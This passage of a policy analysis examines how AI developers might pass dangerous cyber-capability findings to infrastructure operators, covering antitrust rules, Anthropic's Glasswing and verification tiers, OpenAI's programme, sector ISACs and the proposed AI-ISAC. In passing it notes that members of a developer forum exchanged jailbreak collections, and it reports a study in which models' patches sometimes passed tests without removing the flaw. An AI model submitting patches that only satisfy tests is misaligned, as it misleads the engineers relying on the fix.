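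Antitrust authorities have been reassuring about sharing cybersecurity information. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, and the department replies in a business review letter. In 2000 it told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, that it did not intend to challenge a programme for exchanging information about cyber threats. In 2014 it gave a similar answer to CyberPoint, a security company planning a platform for sharing incident reports.

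In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also issued a general statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is usually very technical and quite different from prices or business plans. This reasoning fits capability findings less well because a finding about an unreleased model, though technical, also reveals information about a competitor's next product.

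In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. They didn't replace them at the time, and advised companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. The withdrawal made little difference to groups that exchange attackers' addresses, because it didn't affect the 2014 cyber statement. But it removed the main official guide for groups that want to discuss AI safety more broadly.

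The 2015 Act adds an antitrust exemption to the U.S. Code for private entities that exchange indicators, defensive measures or help with a cybersecurity threat, as long as the purpose is cybersecurity. It doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans. The exemption disappears whenever the Act lapses, as American Banker pointed out in 2025 in *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns*. The 2014 statement stays in place, but it only describes how two agencies view the law, and private companies can also bring antitrust lawsuits.

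### Three kinds of cooperation

A developer that warns an operator runs little antitrust risk, because the two don't compete and the warning doesn't help anyone raise prices. The risk could increase if the developer added commercial advice. The exemption wouldn't protect a developer that told 1,000 utilities to stop buying a rival's security software, or a group of utilities that used the developer's warning to organise a boycott of one controller maker. The warning can name the products that have the flaw, and each utility can decide on its own to buy something else.

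**Developers sharing findings with each other** run a greater risk, and much of it depends on what else they discuss. Consider this message from one developer to another:

> Our next model, which we will release in March at half the current price, can take over a common type of water controller. Check whether yours can too.

The second half may well count as a cyber threat indicator, at least on the broad reading. The release date and the price are future competitive plans, and the recipient doesn't need either. The safest approach is to send the findings to a neutral body that removes such details, and to let security staff exchange them without sales staff present. Developers can also wait until a model is on sale before they compare findings, but this would shorten the head start.

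To prevent free riding, a developers' group might send test results only to members that contribute their own. A small newcomer with no results to offer could then complain that its larger rivals have shut it out. The group could answer that the rule rewards sharing and applies equally to everyone. That answer is more convincing if the newcomer can join by contributing what it can, and if the group sends urgent warnings to everybody.

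**Joint decisions on release or access** carry the most risk. Anthropic was free to decide on its own not to sell Mythos Preview to the public. If the leading developers had all agreed to hold back such models for six months, they would have been agreeing to limit what customers could buy. An agreement about which hospitals or banks get access would look like dividing up customers. The 2015 Act doesn't cover either agreement, because neither is an exchange of threat information.

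A good motive might not protect AI developers from antitrust liability. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. Companies can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. They have to make that argument to Congress.

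Developers can adopt similar policies by deciding separately. For example, one company can publish its rules for restricting dangerous models, and others can copy them. But if the same companies had met in private the week before, a court might suspect that they had agreed on the rules there. Developers therefore have reason to keep meetings about findings separate from decisions about release, and to keep minutes of those meetings.

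### A safe harbour for AI safety

In 2023, Anthropic asked American regulators to clarify which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law allows. The researchers Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield had found in 2021 that several forms of cooperation on AI safety could conflict with EU competition rules. One possible remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from antitrust claims if they meet set conditions.

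A safe harbour could shelter collusion. A few companies that may lawfully delay models they consider unsafe could also delay a cheaper competitor's model, or decide that nobody should publish open-weight models, which compete with their own products. They might sincerely believe that this was necessary for safety. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether it was, because the evidence would be the companies' own confidential test results.

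This objection applies much more strongly to joint decisions on release than to sharing findings. Congress could add the results of AI hacking tests to the definition of a cyber threat indicator, which would extend both the protection from lawsuits and the antitrust exemption to them. The existing ban on exchanging prices and future plans would still apply. Congress could make this change during the medium-term renewal that Daniel suggests, which would allow time to update the Act for AI.

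If developers do need to coordinate releases, a government official should probably be present. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a precedent. It has given companies a defence against antitrust claims over agreements that serve national defence, if the government approves and supervises those agreements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. That agreement took effect in August, about five months after the president declared a national emergency. A similar delay after a capability finding could outlast defenders' head start, so the government would need to approve the basic terms before a finding was made.

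## Channels that developers run themselves

A developer that acts alone avoids most of the antitrust risk and can start without waiting for a government to approve the terms. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both ran restricted access programmes, which give chosen defenders a model, or a less restricted version of one, that others cannot use.

### Differential access

These programmes follow a strategy called differential access, in which the developer considers which defenders could use a model safely, as well as how criminals could misuse it, and gives it to those defenders first. The researchers who coined the term in 2025 describe it in Lawfare as a way to tilt the cybersecurity balance towards defence. Developers often consider only misuse and block the dangerous uses for everyone. That leaves defenders without the capability, while attackers may still get it later from an open-weight model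 or by stealing one.

How many defenders get access depends on how dangerous the model is. A developer can promote a low-risk model to everyone, perhaps with subsidies for the most important defenders. For a riskier model, the developer can check users' identities and monitor what they do. It would give only a handful of defenders access to the most dangerous models.

The developer also has to compare defenders by how many people depend on each one and how well each could use and guard the model. A large software maker ranks high on both. A water utility with six employees is critical to its town but has nobody to run the model or protect the account. More dangerous models require more skilled users, so the operators that most need help tend to get access last.

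Security companies can get round this by building the model into products that a small utility can use. Alternatively, the developer or a government can keep the model to itself, use it to attack the utility's systems with permission, and hand over a list of weaknesses. Both options cost money, and somebody still has to fix the weaknesses. In Lawfare, the researchers complained that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into better defence at the organisations that need it most.

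### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to an initial group of 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic, they could use the model to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, test finished programs without seeing the code, and simulate attacks on their own networks. Once their free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

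The partners had to give little in return. Anthropic said the partners would share information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able", so each partner could decide how much to share. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days and did so after 45 days.

In that first report, Anthropic said about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox two versions earlier with an older Claude model. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

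In June the programme moved closer to operators. Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, from industries that included power, water and health care. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

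The company that makes a town water utility's controllers might affect 100 million people, even though the utility itself never will. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new participants, so a utility manager would have to ask the company whether anyone had checked the controllers with Mythos.

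Ten days later, many of these defenders lost access to the newest model. On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. Anthropic then disabled both for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). It later restored Mythos 5 in phases, and Baran, in Cyber Security News, lists energy, health care, finance and telecommunications among the sectors that would regain it. Operators that had planned their repairs around the model could not have foreseen the interruption.

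In August Anthropic began to offer the results of using Claude Mythos 5 without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert cannot try to steer the model towards an attack, as someone who gives it instructions could. Large customers could now have Mythos 5 scan their code, and Anthropic was working with security companies to put it into products that hospitals and utilities already use.

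### The three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, a scheme for checking security professionals and then loosening the safeguards that normally block hacking work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure |
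| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Anthropic says existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. The US government takes part in a detailed review of new applicants for that tier. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators to use Defense Access.

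In principle, the six-person water utility could apply for Defense Access on Monday and have it by Wednesday. It would have to prove its identity, describe its security work, require a second proof of identity at login, and replace its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it will also need logins that resist phishing, and it won't be able to use long-lived keys. Anthropic also records how customers use the model so it can look for misuse.

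These rules are sensible, but a utility that struggles to install updates may struggle to follow them too. Its engineering firm is a better candidate. A firm that already has access can apply to offer a "managed service", in which its own staff use Claude and the customer receives only the finished work. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. But the firm would probably need Specialized Access to run test attacks on the controllers, and most small firms would find that hard to get.

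Outside these tiers, Anthropic also offers credits to state and local governments, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. Each smaller government can receive up to $100,000, and public water and power districts may be included. If every recipient got $100,000, the $15 million would cover 150 of them. The credits pay for models that anyone can buy, plus training, which may help a town more than a more powerful model would.

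When Anthropic (2026) announced its October programme for critical infrastructure, it said Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but admitted that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### OpenAI's wider door

OpenAI let in more people from the start. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives approved defenders different levels of access to models such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests than the ordinary version. It can, for instance, analyse how a compiled program works, which helps when a controller's maker won't supply the source code. According to *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, a summary of OpenAI's announcement, the company planned to admit thousands of verified defenders, using identity checks like those banks run on new customers so that its staff wouldn't choose among applicants arbitrarily.

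An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a real person with a real employer, but not what they will do later, so OpenAI also relies on safeguards and monitoring after admission. Anthropic at first carefully chose fifty organisations, which are easier to monitor than thousands of individuals. This left out independent researchers with specialist knowledge, such as someone who knows one brand of pump controller very well. Since October, individuals have been able to apply for Anthropic's lowest tier, so the two programmes now look more alike.

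Both companies' models are better at finding flaws than at repairing them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws, using the settings for approved defenders. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates, often closing some routes but leaving others open, or passing the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample. Still, people have to check the models' work, because an engineer responsible for a turbine would worry about any patch that quietly changes what the software does.

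### How many flaws were fixed

Outsiders can measure only part of Glasswing because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own software and don't have to say which flaws the model found. Jeong (2026), writing for the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that Anthropic's total for April to July was more than 129,000 flaws, 33,000 of them serious, but nobody outside can check that total.

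The open-source work is more visible. Anthropic scans free software itself, pays six outside firms to check some of the results, and reports flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain each project. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models proposed | 37,966 |
| Outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
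| Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

A week later Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, published a critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. Garrity called this a "staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 flaws had gone to maintainers but had not been marked as fixed. Anthropic hadn't replied to Poireault's questions when the article came out.

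The gap between 217 and 629 comes from two ways of counting. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the ledger lists 217 flaws as "fixed", while maintainers have released patches for 629, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. The choice of count strongly affects the trend. Anthropic's own total of patched flaws was 421 in September, as Garrity (2026) noted at the time in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. That total rose by 208 in two months, while the number listed as "fixed" rose by 15.

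Even so, 629 is only 12% of the flaws reported. More than half of the reports entered the ledger after early September, so many were probably still within the usual 90 days for a fix. Anthropic had admitted in May that it was adding work to an overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

Garrity's argument about duplicates is weaker. The ledger had 1,654 of them in November, almost all new since September. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that Anthropic had recorded twice, whereas Garrity took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same bugs first. *About this dashboard* also says that many of the duplicates had already gone to maintainers, which may be worse for the maintainers, since they had to read about the same bug more than once.

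The quality of the reports is harder to defend. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only a sixth of the total. Anthropic also counts a confirmed bug as valid even if its maintainer sees no reason to fix it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports from Anthropic in the autumn. Of the 34 that Stenberg had published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low severity, and nine still needed a decision.

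Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities only in public, because of what KIberblick calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This is a rational way for a small team to save time, but it gives up the private period that coordinated disclosure is meant to provide. If more projects do the same, AI developers that send too many weak reports will have damaged the private reporting channel they depend on.

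VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly numbered flaws that it credits to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws were never very useful to criminals, or that maintainers fixed the dangerous ones before publication. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, as KIberblick points out, and that may explain some of the review's tone. But Bruce Schneier, an independent security expert, made a similar complaint after the May report. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it about the rest.

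A few of the published flaws are in software that operators depend on. One is in open62541, free software that lets industrial machines exchange data. Another is in DHIS2, which health ministries use to manage medical statistics. After open62541 is fixed, the equipment's maker still has to include the fix in an update, and an engineer has to install that update at the plant. Anthropic's totals track flaws only until the maintainer patches them, so they don't measure whether any plant became safer.

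### Who was left out

Large technology companies had a two-month head start over most of the power, water and health organisations. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* says that infrastructure operators and federal agencies appeared less involved than technology companies in both Glasswing and OpenAI's programme. It also notes that developers choose defenders without seeing classified intelligence. A government might know that a hostile state is preparing to attack a particular gas pipeline, while a developer has to guess from public information.

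Choosing which defenders get access also gives the developer power over the security market. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, and now also need access to the right models. Jaya Baloo, a senior executive at the security startup AISLE, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. AISLE would benefit from wider access, but the first list of Glasswing partners supports her point.

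Institutions outside the United States gained access later and on less secure terms. The June expansion covered more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the new members included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The White House order against foreign users came ten days later. A British grid company that applies for Specialized Access today must still pass a review in which a foreign government takes part.

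CISA, the American agency that would normally speak for operators, declined to comment on Mythos in April, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), although it would typically lead in working out how such a model could help critical infrastructure. The nominee to run the agency had waited more than a year for the Senate to act. With CISA silent, operators had to rely on Anthropic's own account of the danger it had discovered.

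### What developers promise in advance

Developers have made few promises about whom they will tell the next time they find a dangerous capability. Such a promise would naturally belong in a safety framework, a document in which a company states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the October 2024 version of its framework, Anthropic committed to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's standard level at the time. In the February 2025 version of its own, Google DeepMind said that it would aim to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model posed a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety, and that it might also tell other organisations.

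Neither document included a promise to warn operators. A water utility would have depended on the government to pass the message on, and US-CERT's apparent failure to forward warnings in the 2016 experiment suggests it might not have. The companies also write these documents themselves and can change them. A more useful promise would name the recipients, such as the makers of affected equipment and the relevant sector centre, and set a deadline in days.

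### Speed, secrecy and control

These programmes reach defenders quickly. Some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public knew it existed, which gave them a longer head start than any announcement could have. Access is also much more informative than a warning, because each partner can use the model to find flaws in its own code.

Findings are less likely to leak from a channel the developer runs than from a mailing list, though they still can. If each of 200 organisations had a 1% chance of letting an outsider use its account, the chance that at least one did so would be about 87%. At 0.1% each, it would be 18%. But unlike a leaked document, which nobody can recall, a stolen account can be closed once the developer notices the theft.

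The flaws Anthropic has found but not yet reported may be the greater risk. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November but had sent only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates, and Anthropic may have reported some another way. But Anthropic says it still hasn't reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the staff. A spy who stole the list of unreported flaws would learn of weaknesses in widely used software that its maintainers don't know about.

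Free riding does little damage here. A partner that shares nothing with the others still fixes its own products, which helps its customers, and the developer eventually gets paid. Payment gives the developer a reason to keep the programme going, which it doesn't have when warnings are free, but also a reason to look after large customers first.

Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of every flaw in its ledger, which other developers could copy to build trust. Garrity's criticisms were possible only because Anthropic had published so much. For operators, the more practical worry is losing access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and in June it cut off customers who had broken no rule.

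Channels that developers run themselves raise fewer legal difficulties than warnings do. A contract can settle in advance who pays if a scan crashes a partner's system, though it can't bind third parties such as the manufacturer of a controller. Antitrust risk is low as long as the developer chooses its customers independently.

The main weakness of these channels is their limited reach. An operator outside the programme can't see who is inside, and whether it gets help depends on a company that has no obligation to it and has never heard of it. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be the ideal organisation to run this work. Six months later it made Glasswing part of a programme that it runs itself, with the US government helping to vet applicants for the top tier.

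## Industry bodies: sector centres, the Frontier Model Forum and the proposed AI centre

Parts of such an independent body already exist. AI developers exchange findings through the Frontier Model Forum, and operators exchange warnings through their sector centres. In July 2025 the US government proposed an AI-ISAC that could connect the two groups. But as of December 2026, none of the three provides a regular channel for sending a capability finding from a developer to a water utility.

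### The Frontier Model Forum

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have joined its voluntary information-sharing agreement of March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in AI models, threats to those models, and dangerous capabilities such as hacking. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to write guidance on prompts that could help either a defender or an attacker, and to build datasets for testing how models respond.

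The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential, protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It doesn't say how much members shared in the first year. Its update also gives no example of a capability finding that passed from one company to another, or of such a finding leading a company to change a model. The only benefit the Forum describes is to members' own AI systems, and it doesn't mention any operator that received anything.

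Operators may still benefit indirectly. If Anthropic found that its next model could take over a common water controller and told the other five members, they could test their own models for the same ability and block it before release. That would protect even utilities that have never heard of the Forum. But those utilities wouldn't learn that they should disconnect their controllers, and the safeguards wouldn't prevent attacks using an open-weight model from a company outside the group.

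The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. This would help, since xAI, for one, isn't a member. It also aims to set up channels with governments and other "relevant stakeholders" as needed, but hasn't said whether those stakeholders include operators.

The Forum is good at keeping findings secret because few companies take part. If each of five recipients had a 1% chance of leaking a finding, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5%. Free riders should be easy to spot in a group of six, although the update mentions no rule that members must contribute. The members apparently trust the arrangement enough to use it. The Forum's main weakness is its limited reach, at least for findings that someone at a utility must act on.

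The legal position is less settled than the update suggests. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law and under export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. Meserole also wanted the government to clarify when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily gave to agencies.

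Meserole told a House subcommittee on 4 June that Congress should strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones. Developers already talk to CAISI, and to each other through the Forum, and Meserole saw both channels as complements to the sector centres. Building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting from nothing.

That is plausible, but Meserole runs one of the existing channels, and another part of the testimony weakens the case. Meserole argued that Mythos Preview should have surprised nobody, because researchers had forecast in early 2025 that the best score on a programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year, and Mythos scored 93%. (On Epoch AI's index, which mostly measures exploit writing, the model was about seven months ahead of trend.) Yet Meserole also said that policymakers had known relatively little about where hacking abilities were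 heading. If the trend was clear, the people running the existing channels had more than a year to tell policymakers about it.

### Sector centres as the last step

A developer that has found a way to break into a type of controller usually doesn't know who owns one. The water sector's centre can ask its members whether they do, and its staff know how utilities use such equipment. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC told Utility Dive that the centres already provide threat intelligence with "sector-specific context".

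The sector centres have less experience with AI. Leaders of three centres told a conference panel in 2026 that they were still working out how to use it in their own work, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Health-ISAC was looking into whether AI could speed up its alerts and daily reports. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality centre feared that letting AI analyse threat data could break its "chain of custody", the record of where information came from and who handled it. The National Council of ISACs, which Health-ISAC's Denise Anderson chairs, was considering an AI working group for all sectors. Its members would exchange advice on using AI responsibly, but a developer could also use the group to explain a finding to every centre at once.

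The financial centre, FS-ISAC, responded quickly to Mythos Preview. In its April 2026 *Sector Risk Advisory*, it told firms that traditional approaches to managing software flaws "no longer hold". It advised them to patch internet-facing systems first and internal ones next, to end long-standing exceptions for unpatched machines, and not to assume that compensating controls, such as a firewall in front of the machine, were enough.

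This is good advice for a bank, but at a water utility a firewall may be the only protection an old controller will have for years, and a manager who took the advisory literally might install an untested update on a working pump. Each centre therefore has to rewrite warnings for its members' equipment, which a developer can't easily do.

The April advisory was a response to "recent announcements", which suggests that FS-ISAC had little or no advance notice. FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* was better informed, because it included lessons from member firms with access to frontier models. Information had started to move from developers to a few large institutions, then to the centre, and then to thousands of smaller firms. This route is promising, but it depends on developers giving some members access and on those members being willing to share what they learn. Anthropic hasn't named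 the water organisations that joined Glasswing in June, so it is hard to tell whether the water centre could do the same.

Health-ISAC compared Mythos Preview to Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel, two tools that security firms use for authorised test attacks and criminals use for real ones. Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* relayed projections that Chinese companies would match the model within 6 to 12 months. According to Health-ISAC, Anderson advised hospitals to patch faster and to plan how they would take devices offline for patching. Anderson expected old systems and outside suppliers to remain the greatest risks.

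Some hospitals wanted more than advice. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Luis Taveras of Jefferson Health in Philadelphia, which was trying to arrange same-day patching and working with suppliers on flaws in their products. In August the Coalition for Health AI, a standards group, convened nearly 100 health leaders to write guidance on attacks that use frontier models. Healthcare Dive reports that the coalition planned to publish it by the end of 2026. That is almost nine months after Anthropic's announcement, and frontier models usually lead open-weight models by only four to seven months.

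OpenAI has since tried working through the Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, the centre for state and local governments. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) describes a trial in which governments and critical infrastructure organisations use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide what to fix first. Many local governments have fewer than five security staff, so help deciding what to fix first may be more useful to them than a longer list of weaknesses. The trial began in September, after MS-ISAC had lost about 70% of its members, and many of the governments that most need this help may no longer be members.

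The sector centres reach more operators than the Forum does, but miss many small ones. They can keep a secret reasonably well if the developer gives the technical details only to a few analysts and lets the centre send out general instructions. Free riding matters little when the warning comes from a developer, and antitrust law matters little because developers and operators don't compete. Trust is a harder problem because, although members know their centre, its analysts usually can't check an AI test, and Lindemoen warned that members would stop trusting a centre that sent them noise. The 2015 Act can protect a developer from liability for sending a warning to a centre, provided the finding counts as a cyber threat indicator.

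### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

A model that can break into industrial controllers threatens water, power and manufacturing at the same time, and no single centre covers all three. In February 2026 nine large companies, including JPMorgan Chase, AT&T and Southern Company, launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure to work on problems that cross sectors. Several of them had worked together for years in an informal group of banks, energy companies and telecommunications firms.

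Utility Dive describes the Alliance's four areas of work: mapping how sectors depend on one another, planning for several simultaneous emergencies, supporting the government against attackers, and advising on policy. Michele Guido, then its executive director, asked who would make the key decisions about infrastructure on "that bad day". A sector centre can warn a water utility about an attack, but it isn't set up to decide whether to restore power to the water pumps or the hospital first when the grid is damaged.

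By the end of September the Alliance had nearly fifty members in six sectors, now including water. According to the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026), the members will also study the cyber risks that language models create and set up processes for fixing flaws, a new task that fits capability findings well. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are on its list of technology members, but OpenAI and Anthropic aren't. Those three also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. They could take their own findings to the Alliance, although the Forum's rules on permitted uses might stop them from passing on other Forum members' findings.

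The Alliance's members are large companies. Its leaders told Utility Dive that they wanted members with the resources to contribute and would consult smaller utilities. It has since promised to share practical advice with operators of all sizes. In November it advised chief executives to prioritize assets and test response and recovery (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*). A water utility with six employees could also follow this advice, but its staff might need someone to show them how.

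Weiss warned that duplicating or bypassing the sector centres could confuse operators. Ben Flatgard, who chaired the Alliance at its launch, said the Alliance didn't want to duplicate them. The simplest way to avoid duplication would be for the Alliance to work out advice that applies to several sectors and let the centres send it out.

### The plan for an AI-ISAC

The White House proposed the AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with CAISI and the White House's cyber director. It would help the critical sectors exchange "AI-security threat information and intelligence", according to the plan as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

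Progress on the proposed AI centre has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was moving through the government, with no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that officials were still considering several options and how to balance government and industry leadership. Ten months later there is no sign that the centre has opened.

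CISA's position has since weakened. It was supposed to help build the AI-ISAC, but President Trump's AI task force doesn't include it. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts said the task force could struggle to work with operators as a result.

The proposed AI centre would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, which makes it harder to decide who should belong. Banks run similar systems and face similar criminals, so an alert that helps one bank will often help another. An AI centre might include OpenAI, a data centre company and a hospital. OpenAI would want to hear about attempts to steal its models, but the hospital could do nothing with that information.

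The phrase "AI-security threat" has the same problem. It could mean an attack on an AI system, such as tampering with the training data for a hospital's diagnostic model, or an attack that uses AI, such as a model breaking into the hospital's network. A water utility that uses no AI needs to hear only about the second kind.

### Who should belong

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that the Action Plan's centre would cover the sectors that use AI but not the companies that develop it. Their report is about secret tampering with AI models, so they want the companies that build and host the models to take part. Their proposed members are five frontier developers, four cloud companies and four government security bodies, including CISA and the FBI. The government would share what it knows about attackers and unpublished flaws. The companies would report incidents, new methods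 of attack and early signs of a coordinated campaign.

Their reading of the plan may be too narrow. In February, Cybersecurity Dive expected the centre to help AI companies exchange information and brief the government, which could then alert operators. Leaving developers out would also make little sense for capability findings, since they have most of the evidence. But Banerjee and Aarne's list includes no hospital, bank or utility. A centre with those members could protect AI companies well while leaving operators dependent on the government for warnings.

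Banerjee and Aarne also want the Department of Homeland Security to create an antitrust safe harbour, because existing protections may not cover attacks such as data poisoning. They point out that the Forum lacks government participation and such a safe harbour. But the department probably couldn't provide full protection without Congress, because a private company can bring an antitrust lawsuit regardless of what an agency has promised.

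### Whether it would duplicate other bodies

In February, Andersen worried that the government would copy what private groups were already doing, but also that industry would later create "a separate, parallel group" if the official centre disappointed it. While officials deliberated, others launched two new bodies, announced in HSToday's *Amid Rising Cyber and Physical Threats, Center for Cross-Sector Coordination Launches* (2026) and AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026). In July the White House launched a group in which AI developers and essential services share information about flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

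| Started in 2026 | Body | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| February | Alliance for Critical Infrastructure | Large companies, now in six sectors |
| April | Center for Cross-Sector Coordination | Infrastructure owners and operators in several sectors |
| May | C2 ISAC | Eight communications companies |
| July | White House coordination group | AI developers and providers of essential services |
| August | Coalition for Health AI's work group | Nearly 100 health leaders |

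A developer with a finding about hospital equipment could now reasonably take it to Health-ISAC, the coalition's work group or the White House group. Hospitals may get several slightly different warnings if the developer tells all three, and some may hear nothing if it tells only one. The duplication the government feared has therefore happened even though it waited.

The case for a new centre is that none of these bodies specialises in AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing channels weren't built to collect AI-specific incidents from competing developers, remove the sensitive details and pass on the lessons. A few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, and it can go out of date within months. The paper considers the Forum a partial solution, with gaps in its membership, depth on security and day-to-day operations.

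Much of the overlap would disappear if the AI-ISAC's members were the developers and the sector centres, rather than thousands of individual operators. If six developers each made an agreement with each of 15 centres, they would need 90 agreements. If all 21 organisations dealt with the AI-ISAC instead, they would need 21. The AI-ISAC could employ people who understand model tests, and the water centre could decide what to tell water utilities.

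This version would reach the same operators as the sector centres, so it wouldn't help a utility that belongs to none. The details would be fairly secure because only about 20 organisations would see them, though a store of everyone's findings would attract spies. The centre could also require developers to contribute in return for each other's results. Trust would depend partly on the government's role. Developers might share less if the agency running the centre could also block their next model, and operators might doubt a centre that depends on each federal budget for its funding, as MS-ISAC did.

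### How experts ranked it

For their July report, Gekker and colleagues asked experts what would do most to improve AI security. "Information and incident sharing" came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Supporters of an AI-ISAC could easily read too much into this result.

The researchers first interviewed five experts, out of 30 they had invited, and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven of them from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas, which brought the final list to 68, and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted how many existing efforts were already working on it. They calculated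 cost-effectiveness as

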